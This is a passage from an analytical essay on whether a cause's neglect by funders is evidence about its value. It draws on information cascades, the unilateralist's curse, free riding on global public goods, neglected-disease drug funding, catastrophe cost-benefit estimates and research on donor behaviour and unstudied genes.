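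Because a cascade rests on so little information, a little more can reverse it. In the 1992 model, with signals that are right 75% of the time, the crowd settles on a good option by the thousandth person in 81% of cases. If an average of one extra signal becomes public along the way, the figure rises to 86%, and with an average of ten it reaches 98%. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest hybrid corn as a possible example. Iowa farmers interviewed about the years from 1928 to 1941 had known of it for an average of nine years before they planted it. For most of that time, an observer would have seen informed people passing up a good option. The farmers may have changed their minds when they got better evidence of its value.

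Cascades also depend on people having only a few options, such as yes and no. According to the 2021 review, if people can choose any amount, and those with slightly better private evidence choose slightly more, then each choice reveals something about that evidence and a cascade need not form. We can therefore learn more from the size of a grant than from the fact that somebody made one. But funders can't give less than nothing, so a funder who thinks a cause is just below the best alternative gives zero, as does a funder who thinks it is hopeless.

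### How much less funding, how much less value

Most causes receive some money, and what we can infer from a smaller amount depends on how funders behave. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* considers a world where all other donors share our values and put each dollar where it does the most good. They would move money between causes until every funded cause offered the same marginal value, and they would leave unfunded only the causes that offered less. A donor would then gain nothing by choosing a funded cause with less money over one with more, and would do worse by choosing an unfunded cause. If other donors gave at random instead, neglect would raise a cause's expected marginal value by the full amount that diminishing returns imply.

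A small model, again with invented numbers, covers the cases in between. It keeps V/F as the marginal value of a cause and assumes that funding depends on V as follows:

log F = a log V + noise

The number a measures how strongly funders respond to value. If a is 1, a cause with ten times the V gets about ten times the money, and if a is 0.5, it gets about three times the money. The noise is everything else that affects funding, such as fashion, habit and ignorance. Let s be the variance of log V across causes and n the variance of the noise. When we can see F but not V, the expected value of log V rises with log F at a slope of

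b = as / (a²s + n)

which is the covariance of log V and log F divided by the variance of log F. If one cause gets 100 times less money than another, its V is typically smaller by a factor of 100^b. Its marginal value is therefore 100^(1 − b) times the other's, and the neglected cause is the better bet whenever b is below 1.

| How funders behave | a | s | n | b | Marginal value in the cause with 100 times less funding |
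|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They ignore value | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100 times more |
| They respond weakly, with much noise | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | about 16 times more |
| They respond in proportion, with much noise | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 10 times more |
| They respond in proportion, with little noise | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.91 | about 1.5 times more |
| They respond weakly, with little noise | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.43 | about 7 times less |

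In the third case, funders try to give in proportion to value but often get it wrong. A cause with a hundredth of the money typically has a tenth of the V, so its overall advantage is a factor of 10, not 100. In the fourth case, funders make so few mistakes that neglected causes have almost no advantage left.

In the last case, funders are good at telling which causes are better but spread their money too evenly. They shift their money only a little even when one cause is much more valuable, so a hundredfold gap in funding suggests a gap in V of about 700 times. Surprisingly, the crowded cause is then the one that needs more money. A foundation might behave like this if its staff rank causes well but it gives every department a respectable budget.

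This reversal requires fairly special conditions. For b to exceed 1, n must be smaller than a(1 − a)s, which is never more than a quarter of s. Equivalently, the share of the variance in log funding explained by differences in V must be greater than a, so if a is 0.5, that share must be more than half. Karnofsky's impression is that hardly anyone chooses causes strategically, which suggests that actual funding is noisier than this. But nobody has measured a, s or n for philanthropy as a whole.

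The model assumes that benefits grow with the logarithm of funding, that log V and the noise are both normally distributed, and that the noise is independent of V. It also assumes that every cause has some funding, since the logarithm of zero is undefined, and that a is the same for good causes and bad ones. The model doesn't fully capture herding, which mostly acts like extra noise. When funders copy a few early choices, the amounts they give depend more on chance and less on value, so neglect becomes weaker evidence.

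Someone who has studied the causes should also use a smaller s, because s should cover only the differences in V that they can't already see. Suppose two causes look equally valuable after careful investigation, so that s falls to 0.1 while a and n remain 1. Then b is only 0.09, and the cause with a hundredth of the funding offers about 66 times the marginal value. *Against neglectedness*, a critique of 80,000 Hours' framework, argues that neglectedness is much weaker evidence than even a shallow look at the cause. That applies equally when neglect is taken as a warning, so we should give it less weight as we learn more about a cause directly.

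Some of the noise may also come from differences in values, according to 80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact* (2014). Suppose society funds each cause until the last dollar spent on each does equal good by society's standards. Someone who cares K times more than society about one result should then expect money spent on it to do roughly K times as much good, by their own standards, as money spent elsewhere. For example, a person who gives animal suffering ten times the usual weight should expect about ten times the usual return from reducing it.

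This holds only for options that society almost took up, since an option it never seriously considered could be arbitrarily bad. The comparison should also be with the person who cares least about the cause among those who still find it worth funding, rather than with the average person. If a few other donors already care as much about animals as we do, they may have funded the best opportunities, and the factor of ten will be too high.

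### Acting where others declined

If a donor who has weighed all this still decides to fund a cause that others turned down, their estimate of it is more likely than the others' to be too high. Auction theorists call a similar problem the winner's curse. When several firms bid for an oil field that is worth the same to all of them, the firm with the highest estimate wins. Even if the firms' estimates are right on average, the highest is usually too high. Armstrong points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) that everyone else at the auction may think the winner paid too much.

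*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) applies the same reasoning to people who want to do good. In its model, each member of a group can carry out an initiative alone, and does so if they think it would benefit the world. Each person's estimate of the initiative's value is the true value plus a random error. A harmful initiative therefore goes ahead if even one person's error is large enough to make it look beneficial. This is the unilateralist's curse, and it requires no selfishness or bias.

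The risk grows quickly with the size of the group. If the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, one person has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the initiative good. With four people, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50%, and with 20 people it is 97%.

To correct for this, each person should ask what the initiative would be worth if theirs were the most favourable estimate in the group. If true values and estimation errors are both normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, a person deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 for each person in a group of two, and to 1 in a group of four.

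The unilateralist's curse applies most clearly when one actor can cause the harm alone and everyone has to live with the result. In 1859 Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia for hunting. Many other people could have done the same, but it took only one, and rabbits spread across the country and destroyed large areas of farmland. A donor takes this kind of risk by funding the publication of a dangerous method in biology, or the release of an organism that nobody can recall. The risk is smaller when others can undo the action, though this may cost them money.

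Most grants can't do that kind of damage. If a charity tries to prevent a neglected disease and fails, the main loss is what the money could have done elsewhere. The donor, like the winning bidder in an auction, should still expect the cause to be somewhat worse than it looks, but has no special duty to hold back. Unlike an oil field, which is worth the same however few firms bid for it, a cause gains more from the next dollar when others have stayed away. So the donor should lower their estimate of V because others declined, and then divide it by a small F.

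The correction should be smaller, or zero, if the others never made their own estimate. Ten foundations that never looked at a cause haven't judged it less favourably than the donor has. If one foundation assessed the cause and nine copied its decision, the donor has only two independent opinions to compare, their own and that foundation's. The refusals also matter less if the others were judging by different values, or if the donor can do something they couldn't, because Bostrom and colleagues assume the initiative is worth the same whoever undertakes it. Where a project needs many funders, its total budget depends on all their estimates, not just the highest.

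The curse is reversed when a project needs everyone's consent. The most pessimistic person then decides, so good projects fail too often. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the veto in the United Nations Security Council. If a cause is neglected because any one of several regulators can block work on it, the neglect shows only that at least one of them judged the work unfavourably, which is weak evidence against the cause.

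Donors who want a second opinion on a neglected cause will often ask people who already work on it, but those people have already judged it worth their time. Bostrom and colleagues note a similar problem with holding a vote among everyone able to carry out an initiative. Some people will lack the ability because they thought the idea was bad and never prepared for it, so leaving them out could bias the vote in its favour. People in neighbouring fields who considered the neglected cause and chose something else are likely to provide a better check than its own researchers.

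Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people who could act alone become less likely to do so, for instance by acting only if they think a majority of those able to act would favour it. They concede that this might not have improved history, since mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed brought about much of what we now regard as progress. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, emphasises this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that over-optimism helped to offset the deference. Over-optimism could have the same effect in philanthropy if donors generally avoid unfamiliar causes more than they should.

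For the principle to be useful to a donor, "favour" can't mean "be willing to pay for", because most funders have already chosen to spend their money on something else and hardly any neglected cause would pass that test. A biologist who thinks that publishing a method would be dangerous has made a negative estimate, and a colleague should take that seriously before going ahead. But a foundation that won't fund work on a disease hasn't made a negative estimate of that work if it would be glad to see someone else do it.

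## Why markets and governments underfund global public goods

People who judge a cause promising may still not want to pay for it when nearly all the benefit would go to others. If every funder hopes that someone else will pay for work on a disease, the disease stays neglected even though they all think the work is worthwhile. This is the main reply to the claim that neglect is evidence against a cause, and it is an objection to step 4 of the argument from efficient markets.

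### Public goods and free riding

The traders who bought an $80 share worth $100 kept the gain, but someone who prevents a pandemic can't charge the people who would have caught the disease. Economists call this benefit a public good because nobody can keep others from enjoying it and one person's use leaves no less for anyone else.

*Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, an article in *Resources*, the magazine of the think tank Resources for the Future, uses the example of national defence. An army protects all residents, including those who refuse to pay for it, so each resident does best by leaving the cost to others. Economists call this free riding. If everyone does it, there is no army and everyone is worse off.

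*Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"* (2009) credits Paul Samuelson's 1954 paper with launching the modern literature on public goods. Samuelson saw that a government can't rely on asking people what a public good is worth to them, because if their taxes depend on their answers, they have a selfish reason to understate their interest. In 1965 Mancur Olson built on Samuelson's theory to explain why groups often fail to act in their members' common interest.

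A national government can make everyone in the country pay for public goods, but no world government can tax countries. Cutting carbon emissions or eradicating a disease therefore requires cooperation among states that would each rather let the others pay.

### How much neglect free riding can explain

Suppose that spending F dollars a year on a global public good does V ln F of good, as before, with V now measured in dollars. If all countries acted as one, they would keep spending until the next dollar did one dollar's worth of good. The marginal value is V/F, so they would stop at F = V.

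Now suppose that each country considers only its own interests, and that the country with the most to gain receives a share s of the benefit. Its own gain from the next dollar is sV/F, so it stops at

F = sV

Countries with smaller shares then pay nothing. If the largest share is 25%, for example, total spending is a quarter of what it should be, and the next dollar does $4 of good worldwide. A country with a 10% share would gain only 40 cents of that. The table gives results for a public good with a V of $100 billion.

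| Who pays | Share of the benefit that the payer counts | Annual spending | Good done worldwide by the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries acting as one | 100% | $100 billion | $1 |
| One country with a 25% share | 25% | $25 billion | $4 |
| One country with a 5% share | 5% | $5 billion | $20 |
| One country with a 25% share, when 99% of the benefit goes to people not yet born | 0.25% | $250 million | $400 |

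Free riding among countries explains moderate neglect, but a shortfall of several hundred times must have some further cause, such as beneficiaries who don't exist yet. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the politician Andrew Leigh, points out that future people can't vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue for damages. Their interests affect policy only to the extent that living people care about them.

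However, the factor of 400 depends on the moral view that it is good to bring happy people into existence. On that view, human extinction would destroy the value of every worthwhile life that could have followed, so almost all the benefit of preventing it lies in the future. If an outcome can be better only by being better for somebody who exists anyway, most of that benefit disappears and the shortfall is closer to fourfold. A donor who sees a 400-fold opportunity here is much like the donor who gives animal suffering ten times the usual weight, because most of the opportunity comes from values that few other funders share.

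The formula F = sV also limits how much neglect free riding can explain. Suppose two public goods each give 25% of their benefit to the country that pays, and one receives a hundredth as much money as the other. Free riding cuts funding for both by a factor of four, so the neglected good must have a hundredth of the other's value, V. The next dollar spent on either does $4 of good.

It isn't enough, then, to point out that a neglected cause is a public good. Its benefits have to be more thinly spread, or further in the future, than those of the causes that receive more. Preventing pandemics and slowing climate change both benefit nearly every country, so if one gets far less money than the other, free riding among countries is unlikely to be the main reason. (The formula assumes that the paying government knows V and responds to it. If it doesn't, the gap may have nothing to do with V.)

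### When one country can do the job alone

In the calculation above, every contribution adds a little to a common total, but many public goods don't work that way. AI Impacts' *Friendly AI as a global public good* borrows a classification from the economist Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?*, which separates goods that depend on the combined effort of all countries from those that need only a single best effort. According to the Richmond Fed, the economist Jack Hirshleifer proposed similar categories in the early 1980s, and theory predicts that free riding will hold back the goods that depend on combined effort.

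Cutting carbon emissions depends on combined effort. When Resources published its article, after the 2007 Bali climate talks, the United States and China were each responsible for no more than a quarter of the problem. A treaty therefore had to attract many countries and give them a reason to comply. The Kyoto Protocol did neither. The United States stayed out, and Canada, which had joined, was emitting over 30% more than its limit.

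Deflecting an asteroid on course for Earth would take only one successful effort, and one country would gain enough to pay for it alone. Neglect of a project like this is stronger evidence that it is unpromising. Suppose a project costs C and would be worth W to the world. A country that receives a share s of the benefit gains by paying for the whole project whenever sW is greater than C. If a well-informed country with a 25% share leaves the project undone, W is probably less than four times C, unless two such countries are each waiting for the other to pay. The project might still return three dollars of benefit for each dollar spent, which would be an excellent use of a donor's money, but it is unlikely to return a hundred.

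Other goods depend on the least cooperative country. When the campaign to eradicate smallpox began, the disease killed over a million people a year, almost all in poor countries. Rich countries gained too, because they could stop using a costly and somewhat dangerous vaccine. But success required every country to stop transmission. The last naturally spreading case occurred in 1977 in Somalia, which still had a government that could help. That government fell in 1991, and Somalia became a failed state. According to the Resources article, eradicating smallpox under such conditions would be doubtful. Funders today may value a similar project highly but leave it unfunded because they doubt that every country will cooperate.

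### Drugs for people who cannot pay

The neglect of drugs for tropical diseases is well documented and has little to do with how much good the drugs would do. A pill isn't a public good, since its maker can refuse to supply anyone who doesn't pay. A patent also lets the maker stop others from copying it. But most people with sleeping sickness or river blindness are poor, so even a firm with a monopoly can't earn much by curing them. In the late 1990s, Africa and Asia had more than two-thirds of the world's people but made up only 10.6% of the drug market.

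*Drug development for neglected diseases* (2002) counted 1,393 new chemical entities (drugs with a new active ingredient) that reached the market between 1975 and 1999. Only 16 of them, or about 1%, were for tropical diseases or tuberculosis, although neglected diseases made up around 12% of the global burden of disease. A drug for cancer or a central nervous system disorder was 13 times as likely to reach the market as one for a neglected disease. The industry said that research was too costly and risky when the returns were so low.

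The next decade was only slightly better. *The drug and vaccine landscape for neglected diseases (2000-11)* found that 37 of 850 newly registered products were for neglected diseases, but most of these were new uses or formulations of existing drugs. Infection Control Today's *Deadly Gaps Persist* reports that four of 336 new chemical entities were for neglected diseases. Three were for malaria and one was for diarrhoeal disease, so none were for the 17 diseases the World Health Organization then listed as neglected tropical diseases.

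These counts don't show how much of the gap was due to missing profits and how much to difficult science. The history of sleeping sickness helps to separate the two. The disease is almost always fatal without treatment, and in the late 1990s doctors still relied on melarsoprol, an arsenic-based drug that killed about one patient in 20. A safer drug already existed, but its manufacturer had stopped making it in 1995 because it earned no profit (Anderson, 2026, *Funders Float 'Natural Selection' For Non-Profit Neglected Disease Drug Developers*). Scientific difficulty can't explain that decision, because the firm already knew how to make the drug.

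In June 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo registered acoziborole, which cures sleeping sickness with a single dose of tablets. The drug company Sanofi developed it with the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi), one of about a dozen non-profit partnerships that governments and foundations have paid to develop drugs with no commercial prospects. These partnerships have produced dozens of medicines for malaria, tuberculosis and tropical diseases. This record is evidence that many of these problems were solvable once somebody paid for the work, and it is much better evidence than a single cure chosen in hindsight, which could be a lucky exception.

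The market in drugs for diseases of poor people is inexploitable, in Yudkowsky's sense, because anyone can see the unmet need but nobody can profit from meeting it. When drug companies ignore such a disease, their neglect is evidence of the patients' low incomes and hardly any evidence about V. Neglect of a disease common among the rich would be more worrying, because a cure would be very profitable.

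Donors don't need a profit, but their neglect of a disease may be little better as evidence than drug companies' neglect, because donor money is limited and comes mostly from very few sources. Nick Chapman of Policy Cures Research said in Devex's *R&D for neglected diseases reliant on just two donors, G-FINDER report warns* that two donors had supplied two-thirds of all funding over the previous decade. Free riding tends to produce the same pattern, leaving one or two funders with most of the bill. But self-interest can't be the whole explanation, because the diseases mostly affect people in other countries.

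Impact Global Health's annual survey of this funding, *Smart Decisions* (2025), puts the total at $4.17 billion in 2023, nearly $650 million below its 2018 peak. According to PATH's *Health R&D financing in Africa*, it fell by about another $97 million in 2024, the third fall in a row. The non-profit partnerships have lost funding too. The Gates Foundation, by far their largest backer, cut its grants to them by nearly a quarter in 2024, and DNDi cut its research spending by 23% in 2025.

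Funding can fall even when funders still value the work. At the World Health Summit in Berlin in 2026, a senior official in Germany's research ministry called the partnerships "an amazingly good deal", but warned them that funders could no longer guarantee their survival. Anderson links the shortage to wider cuts in aid. Britain, for example, is reducing its aid to 0.3% of national income by 2027. Such cuts affect good and bad programmes alike, so they are weak evidence about the quality of any one programme.

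TB Alliance's *Funding for TB and Neglected Disease Research Must Increase* (2025) cites a calculation by Impact Global Health that neglected disease research returns more than $400 for every dollar. TB Alliance develops tuberculosis drugs and was appealing for more money, so it has an interest in a high estimate. The figure is also an average over a whole field, which is a poor guide to the return on the next dollar. Even if the true return were a tenth as high, it would be hard to argue that donors hold back because the work isn't worth funding.

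### Catastrophes that threaten the payer too

Poor patients and future generations have little influence over the governments that could help them. But a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would also kill taxpayers in the countries that could do most to prevent it. If free riding were the only problem, the United States would spend on prevention until an extra dollar bought Americans only a dollar's worth of safety. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, argue that it spends far less than that.

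In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley consider catastrophes that would kill at least five billion people. They put the total risk at about 17% over 100 years, or 1.85% per decade, using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for this century of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Their proposed measures include vaccine research, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect the measures to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

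The rest is standard cost-benefit analysis:

1. At least five billion of fewer than nine billion people would die, so lowering the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 points lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. US agencies infer the value of a life from what people will pay to reduce small risks. At the lowest figure used by the Department of Transportation, $7 million, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
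4. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, this comes to $646 billion.
5. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, which leaves $517 billion.

The benefit to living Americans alone therefore exceeds the $400 billion cost. Under Shulman and Thornley's preferred assumptions (a 0.5-point reduction in risk, an $11.8 million value of life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits to Americans are more than 20 times the cost.

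Free riding could explain why a different kind of project goes unfunded. A measure that cost $1 trillion and lowered the risk by 0.1 points would be too expensive for the United States alone on the cautious figures, but a good bargain for a group of countries that split the bill. When a measure costs less than its benefit to the largest country and still has no funding, something other than free riding among countries must explain why.

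The argument's weak point is the assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds that match our evidence about this one, and suggesting that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This estimate is a judgment that isn't based on data. If the true reduction is below about 0.08 points, the benefits to living Americans no longer cover the measures' cost. A defender of the inference from neglect could say that officials spend little because they expect the measures to achieve little. Shulman and Thornley note that experts disagree about the likely effects of the nuclear proposals.

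The case for preventing ordinary pandemics is harder to dismiss because it relies on an observed frequency. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, which implies an annual risk of roughly 1%. Cutting that risk by a fifth would be worth $32 billion a year (0.2% of $16 trillion), more than the projected cost of the measures aimed at pandemics. Deciding whether the measures would achieve that cut still takes judgment, but much less speculation.

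Even so, the US government added little money after COVID-19. Congress dropped $2.7 billion for pandemic prevention when the Build Back Better bill became the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, and another 2022 bill contained only about $2 billion in new spending. Members of Congress must have known that pandemics happen. Shulman and Thornley blame a lack of political incentives, along with public ignorance of the risks and the difficulty of imagining a disaster on that scale. The Australian Treasury lecture explains that the incentives are weak because voters can see how a government responds to a crisis but can't see a pandemic it prevented.

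Most people also have little reason to learn about a global risk, because learning takes effort and one voter has almost no influence over policy. In effect, citizens free ride on one another's attention. This undermines steps 2 and 3 of the argument from efficient markets as well as step 4, since the people who might have judged the cause never studied it.

Like Shulman and Thornley, the economist Charles Jones (2025) finds that self-interest would justify much more spending. The same lecture reports his analysis of how much society should pay to reduce existential risk from AI. With no weight on future generations, some versions of his model justify spending 1% of GDP a year, and his baseline version justifies more than 8%. The results depend heavily on the assumed probability of catastrophe and on how far spending can reduce it, so they can't show whether any particular programme would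 work.

### Why a good excuse is not a good prospect

Explaining why a cause is neglected doesn't make it more promising than it seemed before we knew it was neglected. If nobody would have paid for the work whether or not it was promising, its neglect has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it isn't evidence either way. Free riding could explain why no country is paying for a machine that prevents earthquakes, but we would still have no reason to think anyone could build one.

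The obstacle that kept others away may remain for a new donor, as in Yudkowsky's simplified academic field. A donor who wants to finish eradicating polio can pay for vaccines and health workers, but part of the difficulty has been that the virus persists in places such as the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan, where money can't guarantee access. DNDi and the other drug partnerships faced an easier obstacle, because drug companies lacked a paying customer and a donor could become one.

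Free riding creates another difficulty for a new donor, even where no single country can block the work. In the example with a V of $100 billion, the country with a 25% share wants total spending to be $25 billion. If a donor contributes $1 billion, that country can cut its own contribution to $24 billion and be just as well protected, because the total stays the same. The donor has then in effect given $1 billion to the country's taxpayers. Donors therefore can't achieve the $4 of good per dollar until they together give more than $25 billion.

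Real governments are unlikely to adjust their budgets so exactly. Donations are most likely to displace public spending where a government follows a problem closely and spends roughly what its own interests require. Where governments spend almost nothing because they haven't studied the problem or don't expect addressing it to win votes, they have little to withdraw, and a donor can also try to change their minds. Shulman and Thornley recommend making the risks more prominent in public debate, so that voters and officials demand more prevention. They think this has a good chance of succeeding, but offer little evidence beyond the growth of environmentalism over six decades and a 2022 Senate bill that would require the president to have global catastrophic risks assessed.

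## How donors and scientists choose problems

Philanthropists and university scientists don't need payment from the people they help. If companies can't profit from solving a problem and each government leaves it to the others, a foundation could still fund the work and a curious researcher could still do it. Someone who treats neglect as evidence against a cause can therefore ask why none of them has. Their absence counts against the cause only if they tend to choose important and tractable problems, since otherwise they will pass over many good causes as well as bad ones.

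### What donors know about charities

People rarely give to the charities that do the most good per dollar, either because they don't know which ones those are or because they have other priorities. In *The many obstacles to effective giving*, Caviola, Schubert and Nemirow (2020) found support for both explanations. The donors they studied were unfamiliar with the most effective charities and had several misconceptions, for example about overhead costs and how local charities compare with foreign ones.

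Donors also underestimate how much charities differ. In April 2025 the Happier Lives Institute (2025), a nonprofit that compares charities by the happiness they create per dollar, put a question about this to a representative sample of 1,999 Americans. It asked how many times more cost-effective the best charity is than an average one, and the median answer was 3. The question came from earlier experiments by Caviola and colleagues on charities that save lives among the world's poorest people. In those, 368 members of the public gave a typical answer of about 1.5, while 45 experts gave a median of 100. The median participant in one experiment thought that the best charity could save a life for $100 and an average one for $150. (The cheapest programmes still open to donors cost around $3,000 per life.)

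Nobody knows the true ratio. The experts' figure is a judgment, and the researchers found some of the experts through recommendations. The Happier Lives Institute gives ratios of 131 and about 1,000 for its top five charities compared with typical British ones, but it recommends charities, so it has an interest in donors thinking that the choice matters. Still, even a ratio of 10 would be far higher than most people expect. Someone who thinks the best charity is only slightly better than the rest has little reason to search for it.

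Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may be thinking of shops, where competition keeps the prices of similar products close together. If so, donors are making a version of the argument from efficient markets. They assume that charities are about equally good and don't compare them, so charities face little pressure to become equally good.

Correcting the mistake helps only partly. Caviola and colleagues asked people either to give all of an imaginary $100 to a top charity or to give it $60 and an average charity $40. Among those told that the best charities were 1.5 times as effective as average ones, 38% gave everything to the top charity. Among those told that the best were 100 times as effective, 56% did, and the other 44% still gave $40 to the average charity.

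In surveys, people express more interest in effectiveness than these choices suggest. In a survey of 1,059 Australians, 79% thought that effective giving should be the norm, according to Giving What We Can's *The general population cares more about effective giving than you might think* (2024). The research report on that survey, *Survey of Australians on Giving Effectively*, indicates that roughly half of donors research a charity before giving. Some of them may only check that the charity is honest or look up its overheads, so probably fewer compare several charities, and fewer still compare causes.

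### When donors can see the ratings

Even donors who have good information often set it aside. In *Impediments to Effective Altruism*, Berman, Barasch and colleagues (2018) asked 401 people to imagine that they were giving $250 to a charity or investing it in a stock. A website with a reputation for extreme accuracy rated 18 options, in categories such as cancer, education and food. The top-rated option attracted 50.3% of the investors but only 32.2% of the donors. In a second version, which always sorted the options by category, it attracted 51.3% of the investors and 22.0% of the donors.

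The donors gave more weight to their own preferences, but not because they distrusted the ratings. If anything, they thought charities were easier to rate objectively than investments. In a separate survey, 126 people considered choosing a charity about as subjective as choosing a restaurant, and much more subjective than choosing a medical treatment.

People also think it is right to give this way. Berman and colleagues told participants about a woman called Mary who was choosing between a charity that feeds children in Africa and one that trains homeless people in her own community. When Mary felt an emotional connection to local communities, participants tended to say she should support the local charity, even though they thought the African one would do more good.

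Still, a third of the donors in the first experiment chose the best of 18 charities, nearly six times as many as would have by chance. A donor passed over the top-rated charity with probability 0.68 and any other given charity with probability 0.96 on average. The likelihood ratio for a charity being the top-rated one, given that one donor passed it over, is therefore about 0.71. For an investor it is about 0.51. Donors' choices would thus be fairly informative if donors had accurate ratings for every option. But few donors have ever seen causes rated, and without ratings the ratio would be closer to 1.

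In two further studies by Berman and colleagues, people chose the most effective option more often when the options served similar causes than when they served different ones. Donors who ignore one malaria charity and support the others may well have compared them, but donors who ignore malaria altogether may just care more about something else.

### Does the size of the problem matter to donors?

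A donor who ignores how many people or animals a problem affects can't judge its importance. The best-known evidence that people ignore these numbers is a bird survey reported in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992). In 1991 the researchers collected 1,205 questionnaires from shoppers at two malls in Georgia. They told the shoppers that migratory waterfowl were dying in ponds of waste oil, and asked for the most their household would agree to pay each year, through higher prices, to cover the ponds with nets. Depending on the version of the questionnaire, the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year.

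The researchers excluded protest answers, extreme amounts and answers without a number, which together made up 29% of the total. In the remaining answers, people in the three groups said they would pay an average of $80, $78 and $88, with a median of $25 in each group.

If charitable funding followed the same pattern, neglect would be almost no evidence that a cause is unpromising. In the earlier model, a measures how strongly funders respond to value. Saving 100 times as many birds raised the average payment by 10%, so a would be about 0.02. If s and n are both 1, a cause with a hundredth of the funding would have about 91 times the marginal value, close to the full factor of 100.

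Real donors may not be this insensitive. The questionnaire also told people that the deaths were "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" or "about 2 percent" of the 8.5 million birds on that migration route. Someone who cared more about the population's survival than about each bird could reasonably have given the same answer every time. Exxon had hired the research team after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, when it expected officials to use surveys of this kind to put a price on the damage, so it stood to gain if the method looked unreliable. A member of the team later wrote that Exxon had not influenced the work.

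Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, argued that such surveys are not usually insensitive to scope. He pointed to more than 30 tests that had asked separate groups about different amounts of the same good, and he blamed failures on vague or implausible descriptions. He also checked a famous claim that people in Toronto would pay only slightly more to protect fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small area. The original graph showed a difference of about 50%. This shows that people noticed the difference in scale, but inferring that a neglected cause is unpromising requires more, because a donor who gives only 50% more to a problem many times larger will leave it badly underfunded.

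### How well the findings hold up

Many published findings about giving have turned out to be unreliable. *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) reports on a review led by René Bekkers at VU Amsterdam, which found that fewer than 1% of publications on giving were replications and that about 60% of those reached the same conclusion as the original. One finding that failed to replicate in field experiments was that people give more to a single named victim than in response to statistics. The finding that donors give more when overheads are lower did replicate, but overheads are a poor indicator of how much good a charity does.

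Research on inefficient giving has replicated reasonably well. Chan and Feldman (2025), in *Factors impacting effective altruism*, repeated four earlier experiments with 1,403 Americans and confirmed at least four of the five hypotheses they tested, including that people prefer to support several projects rather than one. Donors who spread their money give less of it to the best option, so funding responds less to value. Low estimates of how much charities differ have also recurred, both in the American survey of 2025 and among the Australians, who estimated a factor of 1.44 for global health programmes, while experts estimated 10 to 100. Berman and colleagues' experiments rely mostly on hypothetical donations, so the exact percentages may not apply to real ones.

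### People who give away other people's money

Foundation staff may choose differently from people who give their own money. Berman and colleagues asked 419 people in Britain to direct spare money to one of three departments at a medical research centre. Some imagined being donors, and others imagined being the centre's president. An independent firm had rated the arthritis department 92, heart disease 86 and cancer 74, so cancer had the most obvious appeal but the lowest score. The odds of choosing a higher-rated department were 2.2 times as high for the presidents as for the donors. When the experimenters left out the ratings, the two groups made similar choices.

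Other people also hold officials to a higher standard than donors. In a further experiment, 227 people each judged a man who had funded either the top-rated or the lowest-rated department. Those told he had chosen the lowest-rated one thought worse of his decision if he was the president than if he was a donor. But these were volunteers playing a part, and a real foundation's board or founder may have favourite causes too.

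The decisions of some foundations are better evidence. Coefficient Giving, and GiveWell before it, deliberately looked for important problems that had few other funders. When such a funder investigates a cause and declines it, we learn something about both importance and tractability, because its staff tried to judge both. Karnofsky says few funders work this way, so one careful refusal can be stronger evidence against a cause than the absence of many ordinary donors.

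### Why important genes go unstudied

Scientists know much more about their subjects than donors do, and genetics is a good test of how they use that knowledge. Experiments that cover almost all human genes at once give some idea of which ones matter, whether or not anyone has chosen to study them, and we can compare that evidence with the number of papers on each gene. According to *Functionally Enigmatic Genes*, after two decades of intense work more than a third of protein-coding genes (those with instructions for making a protein) still had almost no literature or known function.

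Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, trained a model on 430 physical, chemical and biological features of 12,948 genes to predict how many papers had been published about each gene. They then tested it on genes left out of the training. The rank correlation between predicted and actual numbers of papers was 0.64, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship.

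Only 15 of the features accounted for most of the predictive power. They included the gene's length, how much of its protein was present in a common type of laboratory cell, and how well people and cells tolerate mutations in it. Researchers had already suspected that features like these made genes easier or harder to study with traditional methods.

The history of research explained much of the rest. When Stoeger and colleagues added the year of the first paper on each gene, the correlation rose to 0.75. When they used the number of papers on the corresponding genes in other organisms, such as mice and flies, it rose to 0.87. The 16% of genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. Early choices had a lasting influence, as in an information cascade, but later researchers also had a practical reason to follow them because they could build on existing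 knowledge and materials.

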